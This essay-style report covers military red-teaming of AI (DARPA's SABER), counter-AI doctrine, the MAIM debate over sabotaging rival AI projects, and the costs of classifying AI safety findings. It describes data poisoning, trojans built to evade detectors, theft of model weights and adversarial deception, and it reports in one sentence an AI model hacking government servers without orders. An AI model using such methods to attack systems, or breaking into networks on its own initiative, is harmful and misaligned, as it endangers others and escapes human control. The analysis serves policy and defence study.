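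DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team may place deceptive objects in the vehicle's path, interfere with sensors, or break into the data store and poison the data that the model retrains on. It may also steal the model's weights by hacking if this helps a later attack on the AI. The team was to receive no passwords or weights in advance, though DARPA later said it would vary the level of access.

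DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the share of the machine's normal performance that survives the attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. With equal weights, an attack that leaves 80% of performance, with T and C both at 0.6, scores 1.5. An attack that leaves 40%, with T and C both at 0.5, scores about 2.1, which is 43% higher. DARPA wants the team to improve its score by 40% over each exercise, so it is paying for attacks that are more damaging, quicker or cheaper. Making a vehicle harder to fool does not raise the score.

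DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER "is not interested in defense", though the red team would share feedback with the people who run the vehicles and drones. This arrangement is normal for a red team.

Other answers suggest wider use. DARPA said it intended to give the results to organisations including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also listed the NSA as a partner. When a bidder asked whether proposals could include ways to attack "adversarial" AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The bidder may have meant enemy drones or only the ones being tested. The involvement of Cyber Command and the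 NSA could lead to offensive use, but both also do defensive work, so it doesn't prove that anyone plans this.

The known contracts, both from February 2026, are small. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists one of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. SABER is run with much more secrecy than GARD was. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

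### Military plans for "counter-AI"

Chinese military writers openly discuss attacking an opponent's AI. In May 2025, the army's newspaper set out a doctrine of attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers listed poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods.

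The same article reports an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, gave away its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise shows that troops have practised fooling AI with an updated form of an old trick, but not that the Chinese military can plant a trojan or compute an adversarial example that works in the field.

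Chinese companies also sell software that generates inputs to test whether a model can be fooled. Defense One comments that such tools, though marketed as defence, improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. The same argument applies equally to SABER.

Western writing on the subject is less official. A 2025 opinion article in C4ISRNET urged the United States to develop a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China, including "polluting" its language models. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argued that Australia's future lay in breaking its adversaries' AI instead of building the best of its own. These are individual authors' proposals and don't show what either government is doing.

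Public spending offers no clear proof either. GARD and SABER are funded to protect or test American systems, and neither has a public budget line for attacking foreign models. SABER's call for proposals comes closest to a request for tools to defeat an opponent's AI, since it invites companies to propose attacks that work outdoors on real machines. Its stated targets are American, though a secret programme aimed at foreign systems wouldn't appear in these documents. There is good evidence that militaries want to defeat each other's AI, but no public case of the United States using GARD, TrojAI or SABER to do it.

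### How much the research helps an attacker

Defence-funded research arguably adds little to offensive capability, because university researchers had invented and published most of the basic attacks before defence agencies funded defences. DARPA's GARD programme then tested its defences largely against known attacks from a public toolbox, which foreign militaries and the NSA could also download. Without GARD, they would probably have had nearly the same methods.

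There may also be easier ways to defeat military AI. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council with the office of NATO's chief scientist, concludes that people remain more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers. An attacker doesn't need advanced mathematics to deceive an operator with a fake email, jam a drone's signals or cut a data centre's power.

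But published methods are only part of a working attack. A patch that fools a drone's camera in a laboratory may fail in rain or glare, or when the drone approaches from another angle. SABER pays engineers to overcome these problems, and their solutions may never reach the open literature. The solutions should also work on other machines. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told bidders that conditions in the two exercises were varied enough for the attack methods to apply to new battlefield systems. He meant American ones, but foreign drones also use cameras and operate in the same weather.

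The attacker still needs to know something about the target, as Stuxnet's planners did. An army might learn it from a drone it shot down, and an intelligence agency might steal the model's weights. SABER can't supply the details of a Chinese or Russian model, but it can give people practice at getting such details by hacking and then using them to build an attack. An agency such as the NSA already has hackers who can get those details from foreign systems.

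TrojAI falls between GARD and SABER. Its datasets and many of its methods are public, which limits any advantage the United States gains over other countries. But an agency with a stolen copy of a foreign model could use trigger inversion to look for weaknesses that the model's owners don't know about. It could also test its own trojans against the best known detectors before planting them. Poisoning a rival laboratory's training data would raise larger questions, because it could sabotage a whole AI project instead of one weapon.

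Using this research against enemy weapons is often easy to justify. Armies have long used camouflage, and a pattern that hides a tank from an attacking drone protects the crew without killing anyone. But confusing an enemy's targeting can endanger bystanders, because the commander who does it can't be sure where the missiles will go. A model that has learned to classify tanks as school buses, for example, might also make the opposite mistake and target a bus.

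## The argument that the ability to sabotage rival AI projects makes AI safer

Supporters of offensive capability usually argue that it benefits the country that has it. Some people who work on AI safety argue that it could benefit everyone, because a government might not start a dangerous AI project if it expected rivals to sabotage it. If they are right, using defensive research offensively could make AI safer.

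*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

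### How the threat is meant to work

The argument has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten every other state. If the rival controlled it, it could develop weapons that nobody else could match. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could endanger everyone.
2. Other states can see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and most AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined spy agency.
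3. They can disrupt the project at a cost they can bear. They would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical strikes.
4. Each government therefore expects its rivals to stop any bid for dominance, so it doesn't make one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage should be triggered by an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country that began one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, since people would barely be supervising the work. Companies could still build models in other ways without triggering sabotage.

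Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would improve safety by delaying the most dangerous projects for some years, giving states time to find ways to check on each other. The threat would also make slower, safer research methods more attractive and give each side leverage to demand inspections.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see sabotage as self-defence rather than aggression, because they regard a country that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. Katzke and Futerman (2024) support part of this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, the United States has a reason to race towards it, but a rival also has a reason to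 go to war over it.

### When sabotage would be worth it

A government deciding whether to sabotage a project can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. It should go ahead if:

p × L > C + q × W

Here p is the chance that sabotage prevents a disaster, L is the loss from that disaster, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that it starts a war, and W is the loss from the war. Estimating p requires estimating both how likely the project is to end in disaster if nobody interferes and how likely sabotage is to prevent that.

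The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the disaster and the war would be equally bad, with a loss of 1,000 each.

| | Covert cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project ends in disaster if left alone | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack would prevent the disaster | 25% | 60% |
| p (the two chances multiplied) | 5% | 12% |
| Expected loss averted (p × L) | 50 | 120 |
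| Cost of the operation (C) | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of war (q) | 3% | 30% |
| Expected cost of escalation (q × W) | 30 | 300 |
| Decision | Sabotage (50 is more than 35) | Hold back (120 is less than 320) |

The cost of the operation hardly matters, since the government would still go ahead if the cyberattack cost three times as much. But it should hold back if the chance of war were 5% instead of 3%, or if it put the chance of disaster at 12% instead of 20%. When both catastrophes are equally bad and the operation is cheap, the decision depends on whether sabotage is more likely to prevent the disaster than to start the war, and nobody can estimate either chance to within a few percentage points.

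The missile strike becomes worthwhile once the government thinks the project has more than a 53% chance of ending in disaster. Convincing leaders that AI is dangerous could therefore make them more willing to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would tempt states into such a war and finds that the odds of attack depend heavily on what leaders believe about powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from this that people who advise governments have to weigh the value of informing leaders against the danger of frightening them.

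Sabotage may also only delay a project, and the government would then have to repeat it. If each attack carries a separate 3% chance of war, ten attacks carry a 26% chance. The expected loss from ten attacks, including the operations, is then about 313, but they would avert an expected loss of only 200 even if they were certain to prevent the disaster. On these numbers, a long campaign of sabotage does more harm than good, and MAIM is worthwhile only if the threat of sabotage or a few early attacks lead to restraint.

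### How much a rival's success would cost

The size of L depends on whether a superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for an ordinary nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons, retaliation would do damage D, and acting costs I. Then *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than:

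(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If π is 5% and I is negligible, the prize must be worth 19 times the damage from retaliation for acting to be worthwhile, so both sides wait. The paper assumes that nothing similar would restrain a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most mental work. The winner would dominate every area, so the loser could not retaliate. If the winner failed to control its AI, the loser would suffer too.

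Others doubt that a winner could escape retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures states could take to protect their nuclear forces. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that states can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads intact. If a nuclear deterrent would survive, states have less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, which weakens the case for both sabotage and racing.

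### Whether rivals would know when to act

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contrast a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, with AI progress, which comes in small steps. A country could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step would seem to justify a war.

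*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model may also improve substantially after training, as people find better ways to use it. Foreign spies would have to judge all this from a distance. The essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but the other side would have good reason to resist the blackmail.

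Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Mild sabotage could serve as a warning before anything worse. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond, while MIRI's essay treats a much faster one as a serious possibility.

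The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, but outsiders can't easily tell when an AI company's daily research has crossed a line. MIRI's essay proposes an earlier trigger, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which other governments could monitor more easily. Using such a trigger would mean giving up or delaying many useful applications of AI as well as the dangerous ones.

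### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Critics also doubt that sabotage could do more than slow a determined country. Developers watch a model's training closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another one. It might also spread the work over many sites or put it underground. A copy of the model's weights stored elsewhere would survive the loss of the data centre.

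Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier objected that a country threatened with an attack on its AI programme loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope the programme survives.

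Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Protecting them would take time and money that a country needs for the race. The effort would also reveal the country's intentions and give rivals a stronger case for acting. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model's weights can serve the same purpose as damaging a project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

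Delaney suggests that a saboteur might only need to create doubt. If China planted a hidden trojan in an American model, or just claimed that it had, American commanders might hesitate to trust the model. That is plausible because nobody can be sure of having removed every trojan. But it is a poor way to make AI safer, because the owner may use a secretly altered model anyway, and it may behave in ways that neither the owner nor the saboteur expects.

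MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which people acted out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. The author had not yet seen an exercise in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that states could settle into constant sabotage instead of restraint. The slowdown could still help if developers used the extra time for safety work, but they might spend it repairing the damage and trying to catch up.

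### Retaliation and the pressure to strike first

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the target is unlikely to hit back hard. Wildeford and Delaney point out that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and puts a rough probability on each:

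- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence: 70%.
- China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for. By the same numbers, there is a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. That wouldn't always mean war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. Still, by Delaney's estimates the dangerous outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the good one. The estimates are also very uncertain. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of the hoped-for outcome would be 51%, and at 50% each it would be only 12.5%.

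Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage might also speed up the race, because whichever side reached superintelligence first could block the other's attack. The side that is behind would have to act before that point, on poor information. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The critics disagree about whether to protect data centres against attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr wants countries to hide, spread out and harden their AI systems so that nobody would gain by striking first. Who is right depends on what a frightened government would do after its hackers failed. In the worked example, it would launch a missile strike only if it thought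 disaster more likely than not, which favours Mazarr as long as leaders remain fairly calm.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would spy on each other, misread each other and prepare attacks even if nobody had written about MAIM. They present agreed warnings, inspections and gradual escalation as ways to make an existing danger more manageable. This is their best answer, and it supports talks about what each side would find intolerable, but it doesn't show that increasing either side's ability to attack would help.

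### The debate in 2026

When Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM, AI did much less AI research than it does now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to building new models. This makes the threat that MAIM addresses look more real, but it also makes the proposed trigger harder to use. A spy would have to distinguish research that AI does alone from research that people still direct, and a company could move from one to the other a few tasks at a time.

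Sabotage has probably become cheaper too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the anniversary of the book of that name, describes Claude Mythos as having nation-state-level hacking ability. Cheaper attacks reduce C, which hardly affects the decision, but better hacking may also raise the chance of success, which affects it more. However, the country that most needs to sabotage a rival is the one that is behind, and it would have the weaker AI to do it with. The leader could use its better model to find and fix weaknesses in its own data centres first.

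AI agents have also broken into other organisations' systems without anyone ordering it. According to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news broke during President Xi's visit to Washington in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. If an American model did this to a Chinese AI company while both countries were threatening sabotage, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident. Panda's *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) relates such incidents to nuclear strategists' old worry that a third party could set off a war between two nuclear powers. Strategists had in mind a small state or a terrorist group, and Panda suggests that the third party could now be an AI.

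It is uncertain whether the US or Chinese government sees the other's AI as a threat to its survival. Rendall and colleagues note that a US commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, the sort of bid MAIM is meant to deter. But they find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest. Gunitsky (2026) mentions in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister did write in September that American AI seriously threatened Chinese infrastructure. Fear of hacking is much weaker than fear of permanent domination, though, and may not be enough to justify attacking a nuclear power.

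RAND researchers have put forward several alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch AI progress closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so no single moment would justify a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans avoid threatening a war over uncertain intelligence reports. They do much less about the danger that a country builds a superintelligence it can't control, because protecting data centres wouldn't stop that country from building it.

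Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, explains mathematically why promises of restraint might fail. His simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose, using invented scores, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then gains a point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 instead of 3.

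Root finds that adding "wonder weapons" or the chance of a first strike makes things worse. Shared dangers, such as AI that nobody controls, can make cooperation worthwhile. His result partly supports Hendrycks and his co-authors, since it suggests that states will drift towards sabotage if nobody arranges something better. But in this game, mutual sabotage traps states and does not lead to safety.

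### What this means for safety partnerships

If governments want to be able to sabotage rival AI projects, some defensive research becomes more valuable to them, especially work on which kinds of tampering survive later training and escape detection. Findings about American models may also apply to foreign models built in similar ways.

MAIM also conflicts with the defensive side of the partnerships. The NSA's AI centre helps American companies secure their systems, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. However, a data centre that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to others. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and it would be hard to design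 security that stops them while leaving a way in for a rival state. An AI company would have good reason to ask whether an agency that believed in MAIM was giving it the best protection.

Sabotage plans may do the most harm to cooperation between rivals. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its safety training fails in certain conditions and wonders whether to tell the UK's AI Security Institute, which might know how to fix it. Sharing is worthwhile if:

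b > r × h

where b is the benefit of the help, r is the chance that the information reaches someone who uses it for sabotage, and h is the harm that would do. If the help is worth 10 and sabotage would cost 200, the developer should share only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 5%. The institute might be entirely trustworthy, but it works closely with a part of GCHQ. If Western governments were known to be planning sabotage, a Chinese company could easily put the chance above 5%.

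American developers would reason the same way about sharing with China. Both sides would then keep their worst safety problems to themselves, and some of those problems would go unfixed. This would also be bad for the would-be saboteur, because MAIM is based on the claim that a rival losing control of its AI would threaten everyone.

Threats of sabotage would do less harm to some forms of cooperation. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, or check how much computing a project used, without learning how the model fails. Hendrycks and Khoja may therefore be right that threats could push reluctant states into accepting inspections. Rivals could also share general methods for training safer models, which reveal little about any particular system. Detailed reports of a model's weaknesses would directly help a saboteur, so threats of sabotage give the model's owners more reason to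 hide them.

This matters more now that some AI companies are calling for cooperation with rival governments. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that the world must slow the improvement of AI models and "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". Ferguson scorns the sudden enthusiasm for slowing down. A slowdown would still require each side to believe that the other was complying, and secret attacks on each other's projects would make that harder.

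A promise not to sabotage would help only a little, since either side could break it and covert sabotage is hard to trace. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a different deterrent. States would agree publicly that anyone who broke an AI agreement should lose more than they had gained by breaking it. The punishment could be sanctions, which wouldn't require secret knowledge of a rival's models. But it would be hard to punish a country that had already won the race. Manheim answers that a future superintelligence might take the agreement as guidance on how to treat the country that broke it, but that is a lot to expect of a system that doesn't exist yet.

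## What classification of AI safety findings costs civilian defenders

Fear of sabotage is one reason to hide a model's weaknesses. Governments can also classify AI safety findings, which keeps them from civilian defenders who could act on them. A hospital, for example, may leave its network exposed because the test result that would have warned its staff is classified.

### How a finding becomes secret

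The US government has five main legal ways to keep a finding secret.

| Route | What it covers | Can it reach a private laboratory's own research? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Information whose release would damage national security | Only if the government owns, controls or commissioned it, or if it contains government secrets |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapon designs and the production of nuclear material | Yes, though higher courts haven't settled how far |
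| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes, once the laboratory applies for a patent |
| Contract terms | Whatever the parties agree | Yes, if the laboratory signs |
| Export controls | Listed technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals | Yes, but they generally exempt published research |

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if they can describe the damage its release would cause and it falls under one of eight subjects. One of these is the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that matter to national security, which could cover most results of a hacking test. The order normally does not apply when an AI company tests its own model with its own staff and money. If the NSA runs the same test, or pays the company to run it, officials can classify the result. The order forbids classifying information merely to avoid embarrassment,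 but outsiders can rarely tell when officials have broken that rule.

Nuclear weapons data is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone having to decide to classify it. In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its writer said he had pieced together without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. A model that worked out a nuclear weapon design could therefore create classified information that its developer had no permission to hold.

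Companies can avoid invention secrecy orders by not seeking patents, but contracts are harder to avoid if they want government business or a smooth release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. Confidentiality terms in such agreements can limit what testers publish, even when nothing is classified.

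Export controls can prevent researchers from accessing a model, as well as stop findings from leaving the country. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the June order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as export controls. While the models were unavailable, outside researchers couldn't test them.

University research has more protection. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985, after officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Officials who want to restrict government-funded fundamental research must classify it or leave it alone under the directive. An agency shouldn't label a university's study of AI hacking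 "sensitive" and then demand the right to approve the paper.

The directive doesn't cover a company's proprietary work, so it gives little protection to tests of an unreleased commercial model. It also doesn't prevent classification, and because it is a presidential policy, a later president can withdraw it.

### What secrecy did for DES, and to other ciphers

The history of cryptography shows that secrecy can offer protection but also leave some people exposed. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became DES, the US government's encryption standard. By 1974 IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew about.

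DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key, then replaces small groups of bits using fixed tables called S-boxes. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of chosen messages and studies how the messages in each pair differ.

Suppose part of one message is 0110 and the same part of the other is 1100. They differ in the first and third bits. Mixing in the key 0011 flips the last two bits of each, which gives 0101 and 1111. These still differ in the first and third bits, as they would with any other key. Only the S-boxes disturb the difference, and badly chosen S-boxes turn it into another predictable difference far more often than chance would. The attacker can follow the likely differences through most of the rounds and then guess key bits for the last one. The guess that most often produces the predicted difference is probably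 right.

IBM chose S-boxes that made the differences hard to predict, and after talks with the NSA it kept its reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in a 1994 article that publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's lead in cryptography.

Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found the method independently and published it in 1990, about 15 years after IBM had found it. They later showed that breaking full DES this way takes 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) chosen messages, which is hardly practical. But eight were enough to break FEAL-4, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had published in the 1980s.

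The designers of DES knew the secret, so banks that used it were safer without knowing why. The NSA presumably kept an advantage against foreign ciphers. Designers elsewhere kept making ciphers with a weakness they couldn't recognise. It isn't publicly known whether anyone used the method to read messages encrypted with these ciphers, so the damage is hard to measure.

Secrecy also made good advice look suspicious. Because nobody would explain the S-boxes, critics wondered for years whether the NSA had hidden a back door in them. It had not, but the critics were right to worry about the key, which the NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying the possibilities. Users could not tell which of the NSA's contributions had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it.

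As academic cryptography grew, the NSA tried to slow publication with researchers' consent. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Authors could ignore any request to change or withhold a paper, though some were freer than others to ignore one. When Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, the NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed.

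A reviewer leaked Merkle's paper, and the activist John Gilmore posted it online in 1989. Biham and Shamir then used differential cryptanalysis to break a 16-round version of Khafre, one of the paper's ciphers, with about 1,500 chosen messages. If the paper had stayed secret, customers might have relied on a cipher that the NSA probably knew how to break.

### What the government withheld in 2026

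Executive Order 14409 classifies the hacking benchmark and lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A company might therefore not see the full assessment of its own model.

The framework for early access to models is secret too, although the order doesn't require that. Officials presented it to selected companies on 4 August. Axios reported that they didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies essentially had to rely on memory. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk", two of the tests for whether a model is covered, had a clear definition. Companies would reportedly also have to limit their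 own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, which could delay their safety researchers' work.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that its work "can be seen and questioned".

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework "very partly". The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

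There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and an enemy could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most. It is much harder to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing the definition of a frontier model or the procedure for submitting one.

By 9 June, officials had also reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials, and mentioned concern that criminals could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

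Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. His best example was CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models they might otherwise have adopted. Reuters later relayed a report that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios in about April to co-manage CAISI.

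### Whether publication has resumed

The centre has resumed publishing in part. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, five weeks after the reported halt, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 23 July. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on the newer GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during tests. In November the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

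The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it reported, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But the list shows no new evaluation of a leading American model since June. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that even the Kimi K3 assessment gives only average scores for the best American models, without naming them.

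Confidentiality terms are a likelier reason than fear of helping attackers for CAISI to say less about American models. CAISI needs American developers' cooperation to test their models before release, but it can test a downloadable Chinese model without asking. It also published its finding that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 let users develop exploits, even though this is useful to criminals. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Kimi's developer was about to release its weights as well. The administration may also prefer to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese products.

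The halt may have changed less than it seemed to, because the centre might have published little about American models anyway. The list includes a joint test of a model before its release, but that dates from when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The centre has no permanent leader, and it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

### Who needs a finding, and who can get it

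A finding protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Hospitals need to know what attackers can now do so they can decide which machines to isolate or replace first. Open-source maintainers, the people who look after freely shared software, need the details of a flaw to fix it. Allied governments need both kinds of information because they run the same software. Outside researchers need enough of the method to check the result and build defences.

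Few civilian defenders can see classified information. A US security clearance requires a government sponsor and a background check that can take months, and it is normally open only to American citizens. That excludes many software maintainers, who are often volunteers in other countries. Even a hospital security chief with a clearance might attend a secret briefing and then be unable to tell the technicians or the software supplier why they should rebuild part of the network immediately.

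Hospitals mostly depend on CISA to turn classified warnings into advice they can use. In April, CISA did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. It could still pass on what others told it, but it couldn't use the model to check which hospital systems were most at risk.

British officials had access to Mythos through AISI, but Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the US framework. Allies have continued to cooperate on test methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes shared guidance that a network of government institutes, including the American one, completed in July.

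Agencies can also issue an unclassified version of a secret report that leaves out how they know. This works well when the advice is simple, such as "install this update" or the NSA's December warning to replace vulnerable cryptography. It works less well when defenders must decide how much to spend, because they have to take the size of the danger on trust.

Delay is costly because criminals soon get abilities that at first only the leading models have. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which came out in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Criminals could therefore download a comparable model, and strip out its refusals, about four months later. Defenders have this much time to prepare:

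useful warning = time until attackers have the ability − time the finding stays secret

Suppose a hospital needs three months to separate its medical devices from the rest of its network. It would finish with a month to spare if it learned of the new ability immediately, but a month late if officials kept the result secret for two months.

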